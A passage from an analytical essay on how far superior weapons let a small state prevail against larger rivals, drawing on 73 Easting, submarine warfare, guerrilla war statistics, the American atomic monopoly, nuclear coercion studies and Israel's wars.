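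| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the simulation corrected both Iraqi errors, the Iraqis destroyed more than 70 per cent of the American force and lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. A thermal sight cannot detect a tank at long range if the tank stays below ground level until its crew can see a target and drives up to fire. The fight then starts at short range, where the Americans lose much of their technical advantage. The Americans also had to fight well. When the simulation spread out their formation, as a badly trained unit might have done, they lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both errors.

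These results support both sides of the argument over decisive weapons. Dispersal and cover can defeat a much better-equipped attacker, but a defender who got only one of the two right still lost nearly everything. The defender must also be more skilled than the table suggests. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) explains that, apart from the two errors, the simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans, which few armies can do. A small state with such weapons might crush an unskilled neighbour with almost no losses but ruin its own army against a skilled one.

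Daryl Press, one of several critics to whom Biddle replied in 1997, thought either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough on its own. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment had beaten an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, he argued, Iraqi tanks had fired from close range and still could not get through the M1's armour. Biddle answered that repelling an attack is easier than making one. He also calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin had scored between four and eleven hits in total, yet the Iraqis had knocked out four M1s. Another critic, Thomas Keaney, gave more weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the coalition had won because it had a better picture of the battlefield.

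Press and Biddle agree that the Iraqis were far less skilled than their opponents in every engagement. The new technology therefore never faced a competent defender in the war, and Biddle's estimate of what would have happened if it had depends heavily on a simulation of one battle.

### Submarines, convoys and radar

A weaker side can also build something cheap that makes the stronger side's best weapon dangerous to use. Germany had too few battleships to defeat the British fleet in 1914, but it had submarines. On 22 September one submarine of about 500 tons, with a crew of under 30, sank three old British cruisers of 12,000 tons each in about an hour and a half, and nearly 1,500 sailors died. Fearing submarines, the British moved their main fleet from its base in Orkney to harbours in western Scotland and northern Ireland for part of that autumn. From late 1916 the fleet largely stayed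 out of the southern North Sea.

Submarines made British battleships less useful but did not give Germany control of the sea, and British ships went on blockading Germany from a distance. German commanders then turned their submarines against merchant shipping and sank more than 850,000 tons in April 1917, a rate that would have forced Britain out of the war if sustained. The campaign also helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

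Britain's most effective response to German submarines was the convoy, which it had used against sailing raiders a century earlier and revived in May 1917. In so large an ocean, a submarine is only slightly more likely to find a group of 30 ships than one ship alone, so most submarine crews saw nothing for weeks. Those that did find a convoy had to attack near its escorts. German submarines sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that crossed the ocean in convoy.

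In the Second World War, German submarines attacked convoys in groups, at night and on the surface, where sonar could not reliably detect them. The Allies responded with radar small enough for escorts and aircraft. The receivers that warned German crews of older radar sets could not pick up the shorter wavelength of the new ones. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943 and withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic routes. Codebreaking, long-range aircraft and small aircraft carriers also contributed to this defeat, and American shipyards were by then building merchant ships faster than Germany could sink them.

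A small state can afford a cheap weapon of this kind and might deny a great power the use of its coast for years. But a larger opponent can pay for several countermeasures at once and replace its losses while it tests them. Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that a weapon that gives one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. His example is Ukraine, where both armies answered drones with jammers and plain netting.

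### Guerrilla war

An army that cannot win battles may refuse to fight them. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan in 2001, tried both fighting and avoiding battles with the United States. They began by defending territory. Biddle describes how Taliban fighters near the village of Bai Beche were still in their positions on 5 November 2001, after more than two days of American bombing. Afghan allies of the United States then overran them, which opened the road to Mazar-i-Sharif. By early December, the Taliban had lost every major city.

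The Taliban fighters who escaped in 2001 later fought as guerrillas. They laid roadside bombs, attacked in small groups, hid among villagers and rested across the border in Pakistan. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak, with far better surveillance and drones than in 2001. Its aircraft could destroy almost anything they found, but the Taliban seldom gathered in groups large enough to be worth bombing. American forces left in August 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul that month. Winning took them almost 20 years and required a refuge that American ground forces did not enter. Tens of thousands of Afghan civilians died in the war.

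Ivan Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) is the best-known statistical study of such contests. He measured a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and selected wars in which it still had at least five times as much power as the other. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, but its success rate fell steadily over that period.

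He also sorted the wars by strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to break the enemy's will to keep fighting. The last two rows of the table come from a summary by the French Ministry of Defence (2013).

| Wars | Number | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
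| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |
| Both sides used the same approach | 151 | 76.8% |
| The sides used opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% |

Arreguin-Toft argues that a weak side can avoid a quick defeat by taking the opposite approach to its enemy's, and that a long, costly war becomes unpopular in a country whose survival is not at stake. But the sides used opposite approaches in only 22 wars, and weak sides won 14 of those. Weak sides also won about 35 wars in which both sides fought the same way, so most of their victories need another explanation. Some writers credit the spread of modern arms, as at Adwa. Others point to nationalism, which made colonial subjects less willing to accept foreign rule. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side cares more about the outcome. Arreguin-Toft objects that this explains why strong states lose but not why they have lost more often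 over time.

His measure of power also exaggerates differences in size. A country with a little over three times its opponent's population and three times its soldiers counts as ten times as powerful. The measure leaves out technology, so the study cannot show how often better weapons win. Arreguin-Toft would still classify a small state with a superior weapon as the weak side in a war with any much larger rival, and weak sides lost more than seven wars in ten.

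### How well strength predicts victory

In *Military Power*, Biddle makes the broader claim that the standard measures of military strength are "no better than coin flips" at predicting who wins. The most widely used index combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Biddle tested his own theory against explanations based on numbers and technology, using three case studies, three datasets on past wars and battles, and the simulations of 73 Easting. He reports that his theory fitted all three datasets better than its rivals. No dataset records how well armies used cover or reserves, so he had to infer this from indirect indicators. He left out guerrilla, naval and nuclear war.

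Jan Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, found a similar result in nine conflicts between great powers over about 160 years. The side that spent more on its armed forces before the war won six, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine cases are too few to prove much, since picking winners by coin toss would give at least six correct picks about a quarter of the time.

Michael Beckley makes the strongest challenge to Biddle in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010). He agrees that counting soldiers and weapons predicts battles poorly, but thinks the main missing factor is economic development. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports that income per person was the best predictor in the 381 battles he studied, fought between 1898 and 1987. Once he allowed for development, culture and education no longer mattered, and democracy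 seemed to make armies slightly worse. If he is right, rich small states should fight well for their size, but his result concerns how well each soldier fights, and small states still have few soldiers.

Biddle's approach is not a proven way to forecast wars either. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that Biddle himself said predictions based on tactics, training and leadership had a poor record.

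All these studies may also underestimate overwhelming advantages. Governments that expect certain defeat may give way without fighting, which would leave mostly wars whose outcome was in doubt. A weapon that made resistance futile might therefore hardly appear in the statistics on war. Biddle acknowledges this problem and used simulations partly to get around it.

### Defeating an army and governing a population

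American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. The United States then spent more than eight years trying to establish the government it wanted, and about 4,500 of its soldiers died. Weisiger argues that it failed to impose its preferred form of government in Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

Defeating an army takes days or weeks of concentrated firepower, and a better weapon can multiply each soldier's firepower many times. Governing a hostile population takes people who stay for years, speak the language, collect taxes and know who lives in which house. A patrol can still watch only one street at a time, even if its guns fire 20 times as fast.

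The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents suggested a rule of thumb of at least 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, counting both local and foreign forces. It warned that the right number depends on the situation. By that rule, a state of ten million people, about the size of Israel, would need two million soldiers and police to hold down countries with 100 million people. That force would be equal to a fifth of the small state's population, compared with about 0.6 per cent of the population of the United States.

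Britain's war against the two Boer republics of southern Africa shows how much force it can take to defeat guerrillas without much local help. British troops had captured both capitals by June 1900, but the Boers fought on in small mounted groups for almost two more years. Britain and its colonies eventually sent about 450,000 soldiers against Boer forces that totalled fewer than 90,000 over the whole war. British forces burned farms and put civilians in camps, where more than 40,000 people died. Britain won, but few small states could have sent an army that size.

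An occupier needs far fewer people if local elites cooperate, which is how Portugal, Spain and Britain all gained so much with so few troops. In 1900 about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers held an Indian empire of nearly 300 million, fewer than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a small state could control 100 million people with about 77,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them local. But a ruler who depends on local soldiers has to keep them loyal, and in 1857 much of Britain's Indian army in Bengal rebelled.

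A hegemon does not have to occupy other countries if its threats are enough, but Biddle doubts that bombing cities and leaders alone can often force a government to give way. In his account, bombing failed in Korea and Vietnam, and Serbia made concessions in 1999 only after NATO began preparing to invade Kosovo. He thinks the most credible threat the United States can make is to march on a capital and remove its government, and that this ability strengthens all its lesser threats. A small state with an excellent air force but too few soldiers to hold a foreign capital can hardly make that threat to a large country.

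## Why did the American atomic monopoly not give control over the Soviet Union?

Like a small state, the United States could not have marched on Moscow in the late 1940s, but for four years it was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the closest history has come to a test of what a single decisive weapon can do. The United States was also far stronger than a small state would be, with an economy roughly three times the size of the Soviet one and two oceans protecting it from any hostile army.

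The bomb helped bring Japan under complete American control. Japan surrendered in August 1945, within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Allies occupied it until 1952. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and merchant shipping, American bombers had burned dozens of its cities, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union was in a much better position, with the largest army in Europe and no enemy left to fight. During the American monopoly, Stalin helped communist parties take power across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

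### Few bombs and few crews

The American arsenal was very small for most of this period. In September 1945 air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two. The United States did not reach even the lower figure until about the last year of its monopoly.

| Year | Official count | NRDC estimate, end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
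| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The right-hand column comes from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental organisation. The government released official figures in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. These are lower than NRDC's, at least partly because most seem to date from mid-year.

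The United States could not use its early atomic bombs at short notice, because they were kits of parts that a team of about 39 people needed more than two days to assemble. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes a shortage of such teams even for the few bombs that existed. It also says that technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the Hanford site, whose reactors made the plutonium for the cores and the polonium for the devices that started the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in about four and a half months, so a long shutdown would have disabled existing bombs as well as preventing new ones. Planners then thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. President Truman "looked grim and gray", someone in the room recalled, when he learned in 1947 how few bombs the United States had.

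Bombers were scarce too. In mid-1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, all in one group in New Mexico, and they needed bases in Britain or the Middle East to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, sent his crews on a practice raid against Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as planned. By June 1950 he had more than 260 suitable aircraft and far better crews, but the monopoly had already ended.

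Most Americans did not know of this weakness because the size of the stockpile was secret. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his remarks. Soviet spies had passed on information about American production, so Stalin may have known more about the stockpile's size than most senators did.

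### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked how an atomic attack would affect the Soviet Union's ability and will to fight. A committee of six officers, two from each service, answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues). They examined the opening phase of the war plan at the time, in which American bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Historians put the number of bombs in the plan at 133. The committee assumed that all of them would reach their targets and that half would fall within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

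Even on those assumptions, the officers expected Soviet industry to lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, and not permanently. They estimated that the bombing would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. About 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war with Germany, and Stalin's government had survived. The committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make that government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population. It expected most Soviet people to resent the United States more and become more willing to fight.

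The Soviet army would still be able to advance quickly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, mainly because the bombing would wreck oil refineries and leave it short of fuel. The committee could not say when, since American intelligence knew little about how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored.

Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to Soviet war industry, and urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff to prepare to deliver as many bombs as possible. But they saw it as the opening of a longer war that other forces would have to finish. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they added that the oil industry would suffer more than the average and that nobody could firmly estimate the psychological effects. The assessment was optimistic in one respect, because the committee had instructions not to consider the chances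 of delivering the bombs.

The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in these years, but its army could invade western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, while the Soviet Union still had nearly 3 million. American planners expected to lose most of western Europe in the first months of a war, so the United States could not threaten to destroy Moscow without risking the loss of Paris. The Soviet army could not reach the United States, but a small state that made the same threat against a neighbour would risk its own capital.

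### Attempts to use the monopoly

American leaders first hoped the bomb would help them without any explicit threat. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to make the Soviet side more flexible at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, teased him about whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. The Harmon committee later concluded much the same about the existing stockpile.

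Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the war and left in May 1946. Their withdrawal looks like a better case for atomic pressure because Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

The most ambitious attempt to turn the monopoly into something lasting was a proposed treaty. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto punishing a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

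The order of these steps was the main obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Soviet delegates proposed instead that all countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, which would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could inspect other countries. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, calls the American offer generous but says Moscow saw it as a way to obstruct Soviet research that left the Americans room to avoid disarming later. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect.

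Baruch was in effect asking a rival to accept permanent inferiority, at least in experience, and he had little to offer in return. He also made no threat, so the Soviet Union lost only some international goodwill by refusing.

In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain the next month, and newspapers described them as atomic bombers. None of them had been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the bombs stayed in the United States. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

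The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, though it may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down transport aircraft. Even that would have been deterrence, which is how *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) classifies the American signals over Berlin. The roads reopened mainly because of the airlift, together with a Western embargo on trade with the Soviet zone of Germany.

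### Calls for an ultimatum

Some people thought the United States should make stronger threats while it still had the monopoly. In a memorandum soon after the war, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union should be warned to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have its cities destroyed.

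Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. He believed that a war between two nuclear-armed sides might end civilisation and that only a world government could prevent it. After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, he urged the countries that supported international control to form an alliance and threaten war unless the Soviet Union joined them and accepted inspection. He thought Stalin would probably give in.

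Russell was also willing to see the threat carried out. In a private letter in May 1948, he predicted that in a war the Soviet army would overrun western Europe, that most educated people there would die in labour camps and that the damage would last for centuries. He still thought the war would be worth fighting. In a speech at Westminster School that November, he said the West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, fight afterwards, or submit. In the early 1950s he denied that he had supported preventive war, but he admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959 and said he did not repent.

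Truman's government never made such a threat, partly for moral reasons. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners but conflicted with a powerful national ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic. Truman told advisers in July 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. In 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

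The practical objections were at least as strong. In early 1950 a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote *NSC-68*, a secret review of American strategy. It rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders give in or stop them from dominating most of Europe and Asia. *NSC-68* reached the same conclusion about bombing as the Harmon committee, even though the American arsenal was by then several times larger than it had been during the Berlin crisis.

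American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably by mid-1953. Groves had suggested it could take up to twenty years. A president who believed these estimates had no urgent reason to start a war. He also could not simply have bombed the Soviet programme, because his intelligence services did not know where most of its plants were.

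### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris over the north Pacific a few days later, and Truman announced the news on 23 September.

Espionage helped the Soviets a great deal with the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately gave Soviet agents detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Stalin's officials insisted on building a close copy of the weapon dropped on Nagasaki because they knew it would work. Weapons and Warfare also credits the American account of the project, published within days of Hiroshima, which described which methods of making bomb material had worked.

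By most estimates, the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years. They could not save much more because design was not the main cause of delay. The country had little known uranium at the end of the war, and its engineers had to find ore, purify it and build reactors on an industrial scale. Their first plutonium reactor did not start operating until June 1948. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb on their own, and in 1951 they tested one that was much lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

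### Statistics on nuclear threats

The American failure is a single case, involving a country with few bombs and a reluctant president, so it cannot show that nuclear threats never work. Political scientists have therefore collected later cases. They distinguish deterrent threats from compellent ones, which are meant to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw its troops. A state seeking hegemony would need mostly compellent threats.

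Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats involved several countries, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 50 of these pairs, and its threat succeeded in ten of them, or 20 percent. Challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Having more nuclear weapons than the target did not make a challenger's threats more successful either.

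They give three reasons. First, most threats are made over territory or some other object, which a nuclear weapon can destroy but not seize. Second, a country that used one to get its way would face sanctions and hostile alliances. Third, the country making the demand rarely has its own survival at stake, so its opponent doubts that it would accept those consequences. Iraq, for example, refused to leave Kuwait in 1991 even though its opponents included three nuclear powers.

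In a 2013 article, Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann. He looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opposing countries twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations from 20 crises. The country with more warheads won about half the time, and the one with fewer won about one time in six. Kroenig argues that both sides in such a crisis run some risk of nuclear war, and that the side that would suffer less damage is willing to run a greater risk.

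Much of the dispute is about what counts as a case. Kroenig used a database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that about 85 per cent of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other. Kroenig replied that scholars had tested his database for years, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann's was new. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, the reviewer Kyle Beardsley asked whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results depended on arbitrary choices, such as which country they labelled the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis.

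Downes and Glaser found that very few of the cases on either side involved a nuclear threat. The table gives their count for each study, including Beardsley and Victor Asal's from 2009.

| Study | Cases | Share with a compellent nuclear threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | 6% | A nuclear monopoly helps, but much less once both sides have weapons |
| Kroenig | 52 observations in 20 crises | 17% | The side with more weapons wins more often |
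| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 50 threats by nuclear states | 12% | Nuclear weapons do not help |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats | 100% | Three succeeded |

Beardsley and Asal's result is the most favourable to the idea that a state can exploit a nuclear monopoly. But countries with nuclear weapons tend to be powerful in other ways too, and if 94 per cent of the cases contained no nuclear threat, those other strengths may explain the winners' success.

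Downes and Glaser list three successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American demand that Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat that brought China back to border talks in 1969. They list no American threat against the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949. Truman's government never backed a specific demand on Stalin with a threat of atomic attack, so the record doesn't show how he would have responded.

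Their theory suggests that a new weapon might help a state make effective threats. A government that knows its opponent's arsenal takes it into account before a dispute begins, so those that stay in the dispute are usually determined. A surprise threat may work better if the state making it can do far more damage than it would suffer, because the target has to reconsider everything at once. There is little evidence for this, however. Japan is the clearest example, and it was already close to defeat. Britain and France left Suez after a surprise Soviet nuclear threat in 1956, but Downes and Glaser think they very likely left for other reasons.

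### A larger arsenal or a longer monopoly

The monopoly may have failed to give control only because it ended too soon. If the Soviet Union had had no spies and had tested its first bomb in 1951, the United States would have had between 369 and 640 weapons by then, on NRDC's figures, which is close to or above the 400 that planners had once thought sufficient. If the Soviet Union had needed until 1953, as the CIA expected, the United States would have had more than 1,000.

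The later figures probably overstate what a longer monopoly would have produced, because the Soviet test was one reason for the build-up. Truman had been holding the military budget down before the test. He then approved an expansion of bomb production and, in January 1950, work on the hydrogen bomb. After the Korean War began that June, he adopted the rearmament that NSC-68 had recommended, and military spending more than tripled.

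In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined what American leaders did with this larger arsenal. The title refers to their belief that their nuclear advantage would fade as the Soviet Union built its own weapons. Trachtenberg found that in late 1950 and 1951 they felt too weak to risk a wider war over Korea, but that they became more willing to consider escalation by the end of 1952, when rearmament had given them a large advantage. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His government formally rejected preventive war the following year.

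Trachtenberg's evidence supports the view that a larger arsenal makes a government bolder, but it does not show that the United States gained control over anything the Soviet Union cared about. Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought China to terms in Korea in 1953, but Downes and Glaser say that none of the supposed threats stands up to scrutiny. The United States did not intervene when Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, although it had more than 4,600 nuclear weapons, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

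Those later years are still an imperfect test, because by then Soviet bombers could destroy cities in Europe. The United States had few weapons during its monopoly, and by the time it had many, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. With 1,000 bombs and no Soviet bomb to fear, an American president could probably have wrecked the Soviet Union as a functioning state, but he could not have governed it afterwards. By the US Army's later rule of 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling a country of about 180 million people would have required 3.6 million soldiers or police, more than twice the entire American armed forces of 1949.

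A narrower demand, such as Russell's for inspection, would have had a better chance. Stalin could have met it without giving up power, and the United States had a strong reason to insist on it. If it had worked, the Americans would have frozen Soviet research while continuing their own, which is close to Pimpale's version of a decisive strategic advantage. But Truman was unwilling to threaten a war in which the United States would have killed millions of Soviet civilians and probably lost western Europe.

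## What has technical superiority given small states in recent wars?

Israel has held a nuclear monopoly in the Middle East since the late 1960s. Its governments have never admitted having nuclear weapons, but outside experts put the arsenal at about 90 warheads. Israel also has the region's best air force and intelligence services and has used both against larger opponents, so its wars are the main modern test of what better weapons can do for a small state. The table gives rounded figures for 2025.

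| Country | Population | Annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 10 million | $600 billion |
| Egypt | 117 million | $350 billion |
| Iran | 92 million | $350 billion |
| Turkey | 88 million | $1,500 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | 35 million | $1,200 billion |

Israel has far fewer people than these rivals but a bigger economy than Egypt or Iran, so the gap between them is much narrower than the gap between Israel and a great power. Israeli firms make excellent drones and missile defences, but the country's fighter jets are American. The United States also gives Israel 3.8 billion dollars a year in military aid under an agreement covering 2019 to 2028, and it sent much more after October 2023. A patron can withhold the weapons that give a small state its superiority, as France did to Israel in 1967.

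### Two wars with Egypt and Syria

On the morning of 5 June 1967, almost the whole Israeli air force attacked Egypt's airfields. The pilots cratered the runways and then destroyed the aircraft stranded beside them. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so each pilot flew several missions that day. By evening Egypt, Syria and Jordan had lost around 400 aircraft. Within six days Israeli troops had taken Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Israel's advantage came mostly from training, planning and detailed knowledge of Egyptian routines. Its French-built jets were hardly better than Egypt's Soviet ones.

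Israel's victory in 1967 more than tripled the territory it controlled, but Arab governments still refused to accept its terms. At Khartoum that September, they resolved not to make peace with Israel, recognize it or negotiate with it. France refused to deliver 50 more jets that Israel had ordered, and Israel turned to the United States.

Egypt and Syria then bought missiles as a countermeasure. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, protected by Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and carrying anti-tank missiles that a single soldier could steer to the target. Israel lost about 100 combat aircraft, roughly a quarter of its force. It recovered partly because Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its missiles on 14 October and lost about 200 of them that day. Israeli tanks crossed the canal soon afterwards and destroyed missile batteries, which let Israeli aircraft return. By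 then American transport planes were flying ammunition and equipment to Israel.

Egypt lost the later battles, but under the peace treaty of 1979 Israel returned all of Sinai and Egypt recognised Israel. Israeli superiority probably helped bring about the treaty, because Egypt's leaders had concluded that they could not recover the land by force. But Israel had to trade territory for peace with its strongest enemy, which a hegemon would not have needed to do.

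By most accounts Israel already had nuclear weapons in 1973. They did not deter an attack on land it had occupied, though they may have discouraged a deeper advance. Hungarian Conservative's *When the Balancer Falls* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who in 2012 called Israel's nuclear monopoly "remarkably durable" and was surprised that a state able to balance it had taken so long to appear. Israel prolonged the monopoly by bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. It has now lasted nearly sixty years, much longer than America's monopoly on stealth aircraft, but it has not given Israel control over any neighbour's government.

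### Lebanon

Lebanon should have been easier to control, because it has fewer people than Israel and its governments have been weak. Israel invaded in June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization, and its defence minister, Ariel Sharon, also hoped for a friendly government in Beirut. On 9 June the Israeli air force attacked Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa valley. When Israeli drones imitated attacking aircraft, Syrian crews switched on their radars, and Israeli missiles homed in on the signals. Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day. Over the following days it shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft with almost no losses of its own.

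Israel's political plan for Lebanon failed within two years. Lebanon's parliament elected Israel's ally Bashir Gemayel president in August 1982, but a bomb killed him in September before he took office. His brother's government signed an agreement with Israel in May 1983 and cancelled it the next March under Syrian pressure. Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon until 2000, fighting Hezbollah, a militia that Lebanese Shia formed with Iranian help after the invasion. Syria had lost the air battle completely, yet it dominated Lebanese politics until 2005. It had thousands of troops in the country and local allies who expected it to stay.

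### The fighting since October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas broke through one of the world's most closely watched borders with small drones, explosives and bulldozers, and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's response destroyed much of Gaza and had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians by the end of 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry. In May 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the army to seize 70 per cent of the territory (The Irish Times, *JD Vance confirms tentative US-Iran deal*, 2026). After two and a half years of overwhelming superiority, Israel still had not settled who would govern Gaza, which is about 40 kilometres long and has some two million people.

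Israeli intelligence was very successful against Hezbollah. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in thousands of pagers that its agents had sold to the group. Israel could not have used the pagers as a threat, because revealing them would have let Hezbollah discard them. Israeli aircraft then killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of his commanders. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November, and its weakness helped Syrian rebels overthrow its ally Bashar al-Assad in December.

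Hezbollah was fighting Israel again by March 2026. Israeli strikes killed more than 300 people in Lebanon on one day in April, the highest daily toll there since the war began, according to WTOP News' *Netanyahu approves talks with Lebanon after Israeli strikes imperil Iran ceasefire* (2026). Israel also reoccupied parts of the south. In November, Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war LIVE* cited an Israeli report that the army was preparing for another offensive, 44 years after Sharon's.

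### The wars with Iran

Iran has about nine times Israel's population and lies roughly 1,000 kilometres away, so Israel could fight it only from the air and through agents on the ground. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences for twelve days and killed many senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists. The Algemeiner's *Israel ‘Achieved Its Objectives’ in Iran Operation* (2025) reports that a war studies institute concluded Israel had met its aims. But Israel had no bomb heavy enough to reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. Seven American B-2 bombers attacked it instead, according to Washington Examiner's *The Twelve-Day War, twelve months later* (2026).

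Iran kept more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The Jerusalem Post argues that critics make too much of this stockpile, because nearly a year later American intelligence still thought Iran was about a year away from a weapon. Superior air power had therefore given Israel more time.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. His son succeeded him. In an April interview (Young 2026, *A Military Balance Sheet in the U.S. and Israeli War With Iran*), Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's weapons, said the attackers had gained air superiority over key areas and destroyed much of Iran's navy, air defences and missile force. But they had not made Iran capitulate, created the conditions for an overthrow of its government or stopped its missile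 and drone strikes. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) likewise found that American forces had badly weakened Iran's military without fully achieving some of their stated objectives.

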